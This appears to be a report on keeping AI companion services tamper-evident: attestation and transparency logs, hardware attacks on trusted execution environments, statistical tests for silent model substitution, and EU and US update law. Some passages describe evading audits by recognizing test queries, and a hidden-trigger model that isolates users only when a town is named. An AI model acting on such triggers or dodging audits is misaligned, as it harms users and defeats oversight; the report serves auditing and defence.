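1. Apple builds a version of the server software and computes its measurements, which are hashes of all the code that will run.
2. It adds the measurements to a public transparency log and publishes the software so that researchers can inspect it.
3. When a server starts, its hardware loads only code that Apple has signed and approved for that server.
4. The server gives the user's phone an attestation containing its measurements, along with a public key.
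5. The phone looks for the measurements in the log. If it finds them, it encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can read it.
6. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the user's data.

If an intruder ran altered code on one of these servers, the server's measurements would not match any entry in the log, and phones would not send it anything. An ordinary companion app has no such check and sends messages to any server that holds the operator's web certificate, whatever software the server is running.

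The phone's request also names a particular model, unlike a request for Duke University's duke-current. Apple protects the model files the same way as the code, so someone who swapped the weights on a server should not be able to hide it. The servers also have no remote login, which keeps an administrator from secretly editing one while it runs.

Apple also tries to prevent attacks on one chosen person. Requests carry no information that identifies the user, a relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and the phone encrypts each request for only some of the servers. An intruder who controlled one server could not steer a particular person's messages to it. This would be useful for AI companion services, because an attacker who has read someone's chats may want to alter only that person's companion.

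### How a transparency log works

A transparency log is a public record that its keeper can add to but cannot rewrite without detection. The keeper publishes a hash, which is a short summary computed from all the entries. Suppose the log lists versions 1, 2 and 3 of a companion's server software, and a researcher saves the hash. When the operator adds version 4, the keeper publishes a new hash, with data the researcher can use to check that the first three entries are still there and unchanged. This check would fail if the operator had deleted the entry for version 3 after complaints.

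A dishonest operator could still show a chosen user a different log from the one everybody else sees. To catch this, people have to compare the summaries they received, or an independent company has to keep the log.

The log also gives users a dated list of changes. When Character.AI's users complained in June 2024 that characters had become duller, they had to rely on the company's statement that nothing major had changed. A log would have shown whether the company had released new server software around that time.

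Apple promises to publish each new version within 90 days of its entry in the log or when a relevant update is available, whichever is sooner. A phone could therefore use a version for weeks before any independent researcher had examined it. During that time the log does not protect users from a harmful version, but it would make it hard for Apple to deny later that it had approved that version.

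### What attestation cannot show

Attestation shows which software ran but not whether it is good. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to chipmaker AMD's version of this technology, explains that it protects "the execution environment, not the program running inside it."

If a companion operator had included the tampered October release of the LiteLLM gateway in its server software and logged the result in good faith, every phone would have found a matching entry and sent its messages. An operator could also log a version that makes a simulated grandmother recommend a food delivery service. Phones would accept that version too, and users would learn of the change only if somebody read the published software. Many researchers examine Apple's code, but it's possible that none would examine a small companion service's code.

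The measurements may also leave out the persona and memories that define a companion. If these are stored in a database outside the measured software, an intruder can rewrite them without changing the server's attestation.

Apple builds the code that performs the check into the iPhone's operating system. A companion operator would have to put such code in its own app, and could remove it in the next update. Researchers would therefore need to inspect each version of the app as well as the server software.

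### Meta's and Google's designs

Intel and AMD sell processors that encrypt a program's memory while it runs, so that even the company hosting the server should be unable to read it. Meta uses this technique, known as confidential computing, for Private Processing, which lets WhatsApp users have an AI model summarize their messages. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a design that combines AMD's protections with NVIDIA's.

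NCC Group (2025), a security firm that examined the system for Meta, reports that the internet company Cloudflare keeps the system's transparency logs, which cover the server software and hashes of the prompts given to the model. Logging prompts is especially relevant to companions. If xAI had logged Grok's complete instructions this way, the 2025 edits would have left a public trace within minutes. But a hash shows only that a text has changed, so xAI would also have had to publish the text for people to see what was new.

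Building such a system is difficult even for a large company. CyberInsider (2026) reports that another firm, Trail of Bits, found 28 problems in Private Processing in early 2025, eight of them of high severity, and that Meta dealt with all of them before releasing the feature. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the server's attestation included neither a timestamp nor a random value from the phone. An attacker who broke into a server once could have saved the attestation and the connection keys, and used them indefinitely to pose as a genuine server. If the phone sends a new random number each time and the hardware must include it in the signed attestation, a saved one no longer works.

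In June 2026 Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centers. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), who work at Google Cloud, write that the platform meets Apple's goals for security and transparency. But Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it would phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview, so early requests may have had less protection than later ones.

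| | Apple's own servers | Apple's system on Google Cloud | Meta's Private Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple's chips | Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan chip | AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs |
| What the records cover | Measurements of all server code | Server software, plus a ledger of the hardware in use | Server software and hashes of prompts |

### Attacks on the hardware

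An attestation is only as reliable as the hardware that signs it. In fall 2025, researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that use a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that TEE.fail let researchers extract secret attestation keys from fully updated machines. With such a key, an attacker can sign a false statement about what a server is running. The researchers also showed that the stolen keys could defeat NVIDIA's protections, so that someone could run an AI model unprotected while claiming it was protected.

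*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer whose company uses such hardware, puts the equipment's cost at about $1,000. KU Leuven (2025), the university where researchers developed Battering RAM, warned that the weakness is in the hardware's design and that a software update cannot easily fix it.

The chipmakers replied that they had never promised protection against physical attacks. Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks are out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no countermeasures, for the same reason.

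*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that makes a server keep using old data as if it were current. On Intel's hardware, the researchers could make a machine pass attestation as trusted whatever software it was running. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the device used in the attack costs under $200 to build and that earlier attacks on current memory chips could only read data. The attacker needs control of the server's software and one brief visit to the machine.

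*Mior* (2026), published the same month, showed that AMD attestations can be forged using only software, so physical access is not always necessary. This attack also required control of the system that hosts the protected program.

The risk these attacks pose to a companion's users depends on who has physical access to the servers. SecurityWeek lists rogue cloud employees, data center technicians and law enforcement among the people who might carry out a physical attack. An operator that rents machines from a large cloud company would need help from one of that company's employees. An operator with servers in its own office could attach the device itself, and the operator is the party that attestation is supposed to check. A phone therefore needs to verify where a server is as well as what it is running.

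Ordinary attestations do not include that information. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes combining the processor's attestation with evidence from a second chip that the data center's owner vouches for. Intel has published a similar plan that would let a company sign a statement that it controls a particular machine, but according to the forum post, the necessary tools had not yet been released.

Apple's system on Google Cloud uses the Intel protection that De Meulemeester and colleagues attacked, but Apple also records every machine in a ledger that nobody can secretly rewrite. It requires evidence from at least two independent vendors for the parts that could leak users' data. A forged Intel statement alone would probably not fool a phone if the other vendor's evidence was sound.

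SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes a different weakness, found by researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. An attacker could let a phone check a genuine server and then divert its connection to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying this check, called remote attestation, to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The article names Meta's Private Processing among the affected systems.

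All these attacks take far more effort than editing an unprotected prompt, which requires only a stolen password. Attestation would therefore make most tampering much harder, even on hardware with known weaknesses.

### What a companion service would have to change

WhatsApp's Incognito Chat applies this kind of protection to a product closer to AI companions, although it is a general chatbot without a lasting persona. According to PPC Land, the chatbot's conversations run inside Private Processing after a relay has removed users' internet addresses.

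Companion services are harder to protect in this way because they keep years of conversation, while Apple's servers delete everything after each answer. An operator could store the persona and memories on the user's phone instead of in its own database, and have the phone send the relevant parts with each message. An intruder in the database could then not rewrite them. To let people use several devices or replace a lost phone, the operator could keep a backup that only the user's devices can decrypt.

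The protection would also have to cover every company that handles the readable text. If Replika's servers offered attestation but its outside model providers' servers did not, users would still not know which model had answered. A gateway that only passed on encrypted messages, as Apple's load balancers do, could remain outside the protected servers, but it could no longer filter those messages.

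A user looking for signs of attestation in a companion service can check for a public log of its server software, published copies of that software, and an app that refuses to connect to a server whose software is not in the log. A promise of encryption, like Seewa AI's, is not attestation. It also matters whether the log covers the prompts and the model.

### A test that needs no cooperation

Most AI services do not offer attestation, so researchers have looked for ways to test them from outside. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for developers who pay to use a model through an API. Cryptographers had already designed ways to prove that an answer came from a particular model, but these were far too slow. One from 2022 took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model.

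The tester sends the same prompts many times to two sources, such as a provider's API and the original model running on the tester's own computer. The second source can also be the same API at an earlier date, which makes the test suitable for finding silent changes. The test then compares three averages:

- how similar the replies from the first source are to one another
- how similar the replies from the second source are to one another
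- how similar replies from the first source are to replies from the second.

The distance is the first average plus the second, minus twice the third. If both sources run the same model, two replies from different sources are about as similar as two from one source, so the distance is close to zero. Gao and colleagues measure similarity by counting the positions at which two replies have the same character or token. This ignores meaning, but with small samples it worked better than more thorough comparisons.

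Models' replies are partly random, so the distance is rarely exactly zero and the tester needs a threshold. To set one, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two groups many times, as Kröger and Barkett do, and report a change if fewer than 5% of the random groupings give a distance as large as the real one.

### An example with eight replies

Suppose a user sends "I'm home" to a companion four times in March and four times in June, each time from a new account with the same persona.

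| Month | Replies |
|---|---|
| March | "I missed you" three times, "I love you" once |
| June | "I am here" three times, "I am busy" once |

For simplicity, similarity here is the number of positions where two replies have the same word. "I missed you" and "I love you" match in two positions, so their similarity is 2. Two identical three-word replies score 3.

The March replies form six pairs. Three score 3 and three score 2, so the average is 2.5. June's average is also 2.5. Every March reply shares only the word "I" with every June reply, so pairs with one reply from each month average 1. The distance is 2.5 + 2.5 − 2 × 1 = 3.

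Eight replies can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways. Only the real split and the same split with March and June swapped give a distance of 3. A split that puts two replies from each month in each group can give −0.5. Two in 70 is about 2.9%, below the 5% threshold, so the test indicates a change.

With three replies from each month, there would be only 20 ways to split them into two groups of three. The lowest possible p-value would be 2 in 20, or 10%, so even a complete change of wording could not have passed the threshold. The same limit applies to a user who compares a handful of old and new replies.

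### What the test found in 2024

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. Some were compressed copies and others carried a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. When they replaced one model with a completely different one, the test always detected the change, except when both models came from Meta's Llama family, where it did so about 75% of the time.

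They also fine-tuned a model on computer code and then tested it on encyclopedia articles. The test detected the change more than half the time, even after very little training. This is encouraging for checking companions, because retraining a model to be more flirtatious, for example, may also change how it talks about cooking.

In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 commercial offerings of four Llama models, from nine companies. No single audit cost more than 93 cents. Eleven offerings gave replies that did not match those of the model Meta had published. Perplexity's offerings failed every test, and the replies from one differed from the original model's about as much as those from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect replies.

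A failed test does not prove dishonesty, since a company might have compressed the model to save money or made a mistake in its settings. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, cofounded Together AI, whose offerings all passed. The paper discloses this and states that Together did not see the results before publication. The researchers released their software, so others could repeat the tests.

### Newer tests

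Tests from 2025 and 2026 address more determined cheating. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. It used Gao and colleagues' test alongside another method, and found that the models one reseller sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from OpenAI's versions on both mathematics and science questions. A companion operator that bought cheap access from such a reseller could unknowingly pass the wrong model on to its users.

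*KBF* (2026) fingerprints a model by the limits of its knowledge. Two models may both write fluently but differ in which obscure facts they get right. In trials with 16 commercial services from eight model families, the method detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a seller a meaningful amount of money. It raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a service with itself. With so few comparisons, a method with a 10% false alarm rate would still have about a 19% chance of raising none.

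A provider can also cheat on only some requests. If it sends 5% of messages to a cheaper model, a user who exchanges 20 messages has a 64% chance of receiving at least one reply from that model, but 19 out of 20 replies in a typical sample will come from the advertised one. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual replies that the advertised model would have been unlikely to write, because partial substitution makes a few replies stand out, whereas legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all of them slightly. In the paper's own trials, this method detected low rates of substitution with few queries and did better than methods based on ranks or on Gao and colleagues' distance.

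### Why companions are harder to test

These tests usually compare a service with an official version of the model. A companion operator may use a model it trained itself and never published, in which case outsiders have no official version to compare it with and need replies that the same companion gave before the change. At one message a minute, collecting 250 replies would take more than four hours, and the tester would have to collect another 250 after the change.

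The persona creates a second difficulty. *API-TAIL* and *KBF* try to recognize the model regardless of its system prompt, because an honest provider may add its own. But a companion's system prompt contains its persona, so a test that ignores prompts could miss an edit that made the companion cold. A test that reacts to any difference would detect the change but not show whether a new prompt, a new filter or a new model caused it. A tester would have to run both kinds and compare the results.

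Testers need fresh accounts because a companion remembers earlier questions, but fresh accounts can reveal only changes that affect everyone. If an intruder has edited one person's companion, the tester needs to examine that companion's memories, which a fresh account doesn't have.

Some companions' replies also vary more than a plain model's. Developers can usually set how random an API's replies are, but companion apps rarely offer that setting. Chai's mixture picked one of three models for each reply, so two samples from an unchanged companion could contain different shares of each model. A tester needs more replies to detect a real change when the replies vary more.

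Someone who tests a service every week with a 5% significance threshold has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the model never changes. A stricter threshold reduces this chance but misses more real changes. The tester can instead repeat any test that detects a change and accept the result only if the second test also detects one.

All of these tests would miss a change that depends on a rare trigger. If a model discourages a user from seeing friends only when the user mentions a certain town, and none of the prompts names that town, the altered model will answer like the original, however many replies are collected. Even a behavior that appears at random in one conversation in 1,000 has only a 22% chance of showing up in 250 replies, and a single odd reply would barely change the average. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that a passed test does not certify a service,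 because it covers only the samples the researchers evaluated.

### How an operator could recognize a test

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could recognize specially constructed test questions and send them to the original model. The tester would then find nothing wrong, while everyone else got answers from the substitute model. The paper's criteria for a good test therefore include resistance to such evasion, along with accuracy and needing few queries.

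A companion operator might easily spot a test that asks the model to continue an encyclopedia article ten times from new accounts, because people rarely open a conversation with a romantic companion that way. Testers could disguise the test by having volunteers send ordinary opening messages on different days. However, each volunteer's phone, location and habits might influence the replies, which would make the test less precise.

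The operator can use these tests much more effectively, to check the companies that supply its models. It could send its provider the same 25 prompts every week, with a fixed persona, fixed settings and no memory, and compare the replies with those from the week it approved the model. At 2024 prices, each weekly test would have cost less than a dollar. If the prompts came from realistic conversations, the provider would have trouble telling them from normal traffic.

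An operator could also let outside auditors test its service this way by giving them a test account with a fixed persona and no memory. That would remove most of the difficulties of testing companions, but the operator could run the stated model only for that account. The auditors would still need to send some of the same messages from ordinary accounts and check that the replies were similar.

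## Legal duties on updates

Operators can choose whether to offer attestation or let outsiders test their service, but they have less choice about security updates, especially in Europe. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. From December 2027, it will require companies to repair flaws in a companion app for years after they release it. It does not require them to tell users when a companion's personality changes, although EU consumer law may.

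### Which parts of a companion service the Act covers

Suppose a company offers a companion as a phone app in the EU. It keeps personas and memories in a database on its own server and rents a model from an outside provider. The Act applies to "a software or hardware product and its remote data processing solutions". Remote processing counts if the product could not perform one of its functions without it and the company developed, or is responsible for, the software that does it. The Act's preamble gives the example of a mobile app that needs a database provided through its maker's own service. The companion cannot answer without the server that looks up its memories and assembles its prompt, so the Act covers the server's software as well as the app.

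The rented model is probably outside the Act, because the preamble excludes cloud services "designed and developed outside the responsibility of a manufacturer". The company would still have to exercise due diligence when it builds other suppliers' components into its product. For a gateway like LiteLLM, the company could check whether the maker regularly publishes security updates, look for known flaws in public databases or run its own tests.

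A companion that people use only in a browser may fall outside the Act. The European Commission published guidance on 27 July 2026, which Jones Day (2026) describes as non-binding, although the authorities that enforce the Act are expected to consult it. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the guidance treats apps that users install as products but excludes web applications that users reach only through a browser, unless they support a product's functions. The same goes for progressive web apps, which are websites that can sit on a phone's home screen like ordinary apps, so a user could have two similar-looking companions and only one would come under the Act.

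If the company offers both an app and a website, the two probably share a server, which the Act covers because the app uses it. A separate EU cybersecurity directive applies to cloud services, but generally only those run by medium-sized or larger companies, so it would not apply to a one-person site like Seewa AI.

The Act sets stricter checks for products it lists as "important", including internet-connected toys with "social interactive features", such as speaking. The Eiliko companion robot would belong on the list if it counts as a toy under EU law. The list does not mention companion apps.

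### What the company must do about updates

Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. The EU's legal database marks the Act as changed since its publication, but the main dates have not moved. *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, updated by Ireland's national cybersecurity center (NCSC) on 11 September 2026, still gives December 2027 as the start date for the full rules.

| Duty | Words of the Act | What it means for the companion app |
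|---|---|---|
| Secure distribution | "mechanisms to securely distribute updates" | The company has to protect updates against tampering, but may choose how |
| Automatic security updates | "enabled as a default setting" | Where automatic updates are suitable, users get them unless they opt out, and can postpone them |
| Prompt, free fixes | "without delay" and "free of charge" | Each security update comes with a message explaining what users may need to do |
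| Support period | "at least five years" | The company handles flaws for that long, or for the expected period of use if that is shorter |
| Separate fixes | "where technically feasible, new security updates shall be provided separately from functionality updates" | A user should be able to get a repair without a new feature |

The company must base the support period partly on what users can reasonably expect. Some people talk to the same companion for years, so a company that advertises a lasting relationship would have trouble justifying a period of only two years. When someone buys the app, the company must state the month and year in which support ends. Support means handling security flaws, so the company could keep the app secure for five years and still replace the companion's model every month.

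The preamble advises users to install security updates as soon as possible, while the attacks on LiteLLM showed the value of waiting a few days. The Act allows both, since users may postpone updates. Its rules on automatic updates also exempt products meant mainly as components of other products, which probably include gateways. An operator could therefore test a new gateway version before installing it.

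### A security fix without a new personality

Suppose the companion app has a flaw that lets other apps on the phone insert false messages into the chat, like the one Oversecured found. The company has a fix ready, along with a new version of the companion that is more cheerful and less intimate. If it releases both in one update, a user who loves the old personality must either accept the changed companion or keep a chat that a malicious app can falsify. Some users would refuse the update and remain exposed.

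The separation duty is meant to prevent this. According to the preamble, users should not have to install new features just to receive the latest security updates. Separation will often be feasible for companions, because the persona is text in a database and the choice of model is a setting, so the company can repair the chat window without changing either. Separation is harder when the flaw is in the model. If a model follows malicious instructions hidden in web pages, the company may have to retrain it, which could also change its tone.

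But the duty concerns how a company supplies updates, and gives users no general right to refuse new features. This matters most for updates made on the server, which users don't install themselves. The company could repair the server at noon and change every companion's personality at one o'clock. The two updates would be separate, but users could not accept one and decline the other.

The protection weakens further after a "substantial modification". The company may then fix flaws only in its newest version, if users of older versions can move to it without paying for the upgrade or for new hardware or software. A user who stays with the old version to keep its personality may stop receiving fixes. The Act allows companies to keep public archives of old versions, with a warning about the risks, but does not require them to.

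A modification is substantial if it affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or changes its intended purpose. The Act defines that purpose partly by the company's advertising. If a company advertised romance, as Replika did, an authority might decide that removing it changed the product's purpose. The company could then have to reassess the product's security, but the Act would not require it to ask users first.

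Read literally, one clause could forbid the operator to rewrite a companion's memories or persona without the user's permission. It requires a company to protect data, programs and configuration "against any manipulation or modification not authorised by the user" where the company's risk assessment shows that the requirement applies. A companion's memories are data, and its persona is arguably configuration.

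That reading is probably too broad. The clause is in a list of cybersecurity requirements, and elsewhere the Act treats changes to a product's functions as normal. The clause applies much more clearly to an intruder who rewrites memories than to an operator who adjusts a persona.

### Reporting tampering since September 2026

The Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Jones Day notes that they also cover products already on the market. Companies must report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, using ENISA's Single Reporting Platform (SRP).

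If the company discovers at 9 a.m. on a Monday that an intruder has rewritten hundreds of personas, it must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. A final report is due within a month after that notification. The Cyber Resilience Act treats an incident as severe if it can weaken the product's ability to keep "sensitive or important data or functions" available, authentic, intact or confidential. An intrusion that rewrote personas and memories would very likely qualify.

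The company must also inform the affected users and, where appropriate, everyone else. This is the closest the Act comes to a duty to disclose covert alteration. The Act sets no deadline in hours for telling users, but if the company takes too long, the response team may tell them itself. Small and very small companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they must still report.

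A researcher's demonstration might not trigger the rule on exploited flaws, because the Act requires reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" used the flaw. If nobody found such evidence, the maker of a robot like the Eiliko might not tell owners about the flaw. From December 2027, products will also have to record relevant activity, including "the access to or modification of data, services or functions", unless the user opts out. Those records would make it easier to find out whether someone else had hacked the robot before the researcher did.

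### The AI Act's cybersecurity rule

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems. The Cyber Resilience Act's preamble says the maker of such a system should consider "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, behaviour or performance", including data poisoning. Poisoned adapters and false memories fit this description well, but an operator's changes to its own companion do not, because the operator is not an unauthorized third party.

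A high-risk product counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements and its declaration of conformity shows the necessary level of protection.

Most companions are probably not high-risk under the AI Act, whose list of high-risk uses includes areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, but not companionship. A companion that infers users' emotions from their voices could qualify, because the list includes emotion recognition based on biometric data. Some AI toys could qualify under the rules for products.

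These requirements do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as toys.

### California's and New York's companion laws

California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot partly by whether it is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The statute, reproduced in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), requires operators to tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Operators must also maintain and publish a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm, and warn that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors". The statute does not require them to prevent tampering or announce changes.

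New York's law is similarly narrow. Under the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), an operator must state at the start of a conversation, though not more than once a day, that "the user is not communicating with a human". It must repeat this at least every three hours if the conversation continues. The reminder stays the same when the operator changes the model, so a user could see it several times a day without learning of the change.

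Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), the law covers a companion service only if it remembers earlier interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. An operator might therefore be able to take its service outside the law with an update that stops the unprompted questions.

Both states' rules on suicide could still discourage careless updates. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) makes it unlawful to provide a companion unless it "contains a protocol to take reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts. If an intruder or a faulty update removed that protocol, the operator could be breaking the law, so it has a reason to test the protocol after every change. The penalty is up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.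 Only New York's attorney general can enforce the law, whereas California lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

California has since regulated some updates directly to protect children. A law signed on 10 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), defines a substantial modification as a "new version, new release, or other update" that "materially changes its functionality or performance". From 1 July 2027, an operator that allows children to use its companion must assess the risks to them before releasing such a modification, and must take reasonable measures to reduce those risks. An edit to the system prompt could count, since the definition does not require users to install anything.

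If the assessment shows an increased risk, an independent auditor must also examine the companion before the release. The audit requirement starts later, with the first audits due by 2029. Until 2032, it exempts operators with annual revenue below $500 million, which probably includes most companion companies.

SB 1119 does not require operators to tell users that a companion has changed. Operators must keep their published child safety policy accurate, so an attentive parent might notice when protective measures change. They must also label any advertising they show to children, so a simulated grandmother could not recommend a sponsor's food delivery service to a child unless the recommendation was labeled as advertising. The law has no equivalent rule for adults.

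### SB 53 and changes to model weights

Another law, California's SB 53, concerns "large developers" (Governor of California, 2025). As signed in 2025, it places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

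Developers of large-scale models must report unauthorized changes to a model's weights to the state, but only if the changes lead to death or injury. They would not have to report an intruder's changes that only made thousands of companions respond more coldly, and the rule does not require them to tell users about any change. The rule covers only weights, so it would not apply to an edited persona or a false memory. Few companion operators train models on that scale, though they may rent one from a company that does.

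### Which changes remain lawful without notice

The most relevant EU rule on personality changes is in the Digital Content Directive of 2019, a consumer law that covers paid digital services and many provided in exchange for personal data. A company may change such a service beyond what is needed to keep it as promised only if the contract gives a valid reason for the change and the company clearly informs the consumer. If the change makes the service noticeably worse for the consumer, the company must usually give advance notice and allow the consumer to cancel. The right to cancel does not apply if the company lets the consumer keep the unchanged version at no extra cost and that version still works as promised.

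Under this rule, an operator would find it hard to defend removing romantic conversation from a paid companion without telling users. The rule's application to a small persona edit is less clear, because the operator could argue that replies always vary and that it still provides the service it promised.

| Change | Notice in the EU | Notice under California's and New York's companion laws |
|---|---|---|
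| The operator removes a major feature or makes the companion much colder | Probably required by consumer law | Not required |
| The operator switches to another model with similar behavior | Uncertain | Not required |
| The operator repairs a security flaw | From December 2027, it must publish information about the flaw, sometimes after a delay | Not required |
| An intruder rewrites personas or memories | Required now if the Cyber Resilience Act covers the service and the incident is severe | Not required |

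The companion laws in California and New York therefore allow operators to make an adult's companion colder, replace its model or add a filter without giving notice. An operator that falsely denied a change, or removed something it had promised to paying subscribers, could still face a claim under other laws for deceiving consumers. Users would need evidence of the change, but neither state's companion law requires operators to keep a record of changes for users.
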